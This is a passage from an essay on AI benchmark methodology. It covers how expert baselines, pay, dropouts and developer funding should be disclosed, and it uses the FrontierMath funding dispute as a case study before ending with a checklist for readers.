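A fee is hard to interpret without the hours worked. For *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of language models' cognitive abilities, 36 people could each earn a flat $70 for a test lasting up to about five hours. That works out to $14 an hour for five hours of work, or $35 an hour for two. Only people whose answers passed quality checks were paid, so the risk of earning nothing also affected who would take part and how carefully they would work.

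Dropouts can affect a baseline as much as recruitment does. Suppose 20 experts start a test and the 12 who finish average 50%, which is published as the baseline. If the eight who left would have averaged 30%, the average for all 20 would have been 42%. A model that scored 45% would fall below the published baseline but above the average for all 20 recruits.

The best disclosure is a diagram showing how many people the organisers screened, enrolled, lost and excluded. Medical researchers publish these diagrams, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends them for AI trials. It also advises organisers to set the reasons for exclusion in advance and to have someone review violations without knowing which group a participant was in. Otherwise, the organisers could choose whom to exclude after seeing how each choice changes the result.

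A study's results alone don't show everyone who declined to take part. Readers could interpret METR's developer study properly only because METR also reported that people had refused to join or had withheld tasks.

### Who pays, who sees the results and who can stop them

An expert's employer and a study's funder are often different organisations. A marketplace may pay the expert, an evaluator may pay the marketplace, and an AI developer may pay the evaluator. A useful disclosure names the organisation that the money originally came from.

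A disclosure should also cover interests that don't involve a direct payment. Many of SciPredict's authors work at Scale AI, which sells expert-written data to AI developers. The paper's finding that expert-written background information improved models' accuracy by about three percentage points suits that business. This doesn't make the finding wrong, and other researchers can check it because the data and code are public.

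Some confidentiality is necessary to protect test questions and dangerous biological details. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish its statement. Contract terms that stop experts from naming the funder, describing their working conditions or disagreeing with the published conclusion are much harder to justify.

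A right to veto publication is worse still, because readers never see the vetoed results. If a developer commissions five evaluations and allows only the two most favourable to appear, both can be accurate and together still give a misleading picture. A developer can reasonably ask for a short period to check a draft for dangerous information, but the contract should limit that review to security and give the evaluator the final decision on everything else.

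### The FrontierMath dispute

Late disclosure can do a lot of damage even when no one has shown that a result was false, as happened with FrontierMath. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI's paper first acknowledged OpenAI's support that day, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

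The post's author, an Epoch AI contractor according to Fortune (2025), complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Their confidentiality agreements covered only the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Most had reportedly assumed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

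Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a separate set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

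Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu apologised and wrote that the contract had prevented the organisation from naming its funder. But Epoch AI acknowledged in its clarification that it could have told contributors an AI company was paying. Its director later wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it had disclosed the funding only to contributors who asked. Few people would think to ask without a reason to suspect the arrangement.

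The arrangement also made o3's score harder to trust. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several commenters on LessWrong replied that OpenAI could still test many versions of a model on them and keep whatever worked best, which could raise the score without any training on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine but said the organisation couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test on the unseen problems.

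Epoch AI has since promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access, tell contributors about funding before they start and name the funders when it releases a benchmark. These are good rules, but they came too late for FrontierMath. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of it, according to a notice on the benchmark's page. In 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that this access had "diminished confidence" in OpenAI's results.

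### Does a developer's money compromise experts?

The argument that it does rests partly on examples from other industries. McCaslin and colleagues point to tobacco companies, which funded sympathetic scientists, and to Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. The tobacco example is especially relevant to expert panels, because a company that chooses whom to fund can get favorable opinions without asking anyone to lie. An AI developer could do the same by rehiring the graders whose verdicts it liked.

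The risk of bias towards the funder depends on the contractor's job. A baseliner whose answers are scored by computer can do little to favour the funder except not try. A red teamer who rates how much a model helped has much more opportunity, and may hope for another contract.

People usually reply that only developers can pay for this work and provide the models. They are largely right about the models for tests before release, since only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model or switch off its safeguards.

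Philanthropy could pay for some large benchmarks. One commenter on LessWrong estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million, and in October 2026 Epoch AI received $22.7 million in general support from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. However, Epoch AI had approached several other funders before it agreed to work with OpenAI. Developers' money can also improve an evaluation. OpenAI paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026, and Epoch AI corrected or removed many faulty problems that year.

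Limiting what developer money can influence is more practical than refusing it all, which would leave many models untested. First Proof (2026), a test of AI systems on research mathematics, had 30 experts grade solutions without knowing which system had produced them. Anthropic had supplied the software around one of the five systems, but graders who couldn't identify its answers would have found it hard to favour them. The organisers also published the problems, solutions, referee reports and costs, so other mathematicians can check the grades.

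Shared funding is another option. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a research charity, are backing a $15 million effort to pay mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). If the charity alone chooses the reviewers, neither company can reward a lenient one, but pooling the money protects the reviewers' independence much less if the companies help choose them.

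Access to a model can come with limits on what an evaluator may publish. In 2025, Epoch AI was considering testing models before release but worried that confidentiality agreements would prevent it from sharing what it learned. An evaluator should secure the right to publish before it signs, when it has the most bargaining power and neither side knows the results.

### A checklist for readers

Few reports answer all of these questions, though TasteVal answers more than most by describing its experts' backgrounds, hours and pay. If an answer is missing, readers have reason to ask the organisers and to be less confident in the comparison until they reply.

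- How many experts took part, and how closely did their recent work match the questions?
- Where did the organisers find them, and who checked their qualifications and skill?
- What was the hourly rate, and how does it compare with what such people usually earn?
- Did the organisers pay by the hour, by the task or by results, and could anyone finish the work and receive nothing?
- How many hours did people have, how many did they use, and which tools could they use?
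- How many people did the organisers invite, enrol, lose and exclude, and for what reasons?
- Who ultimately funded the work, and did the experts know before they agreed to take part?
- Did the developer have access to the questions or answers before the test?
- Could anyone delay, change or veto the published result?
- What do the confidentiality terms prevent the experts from saying?
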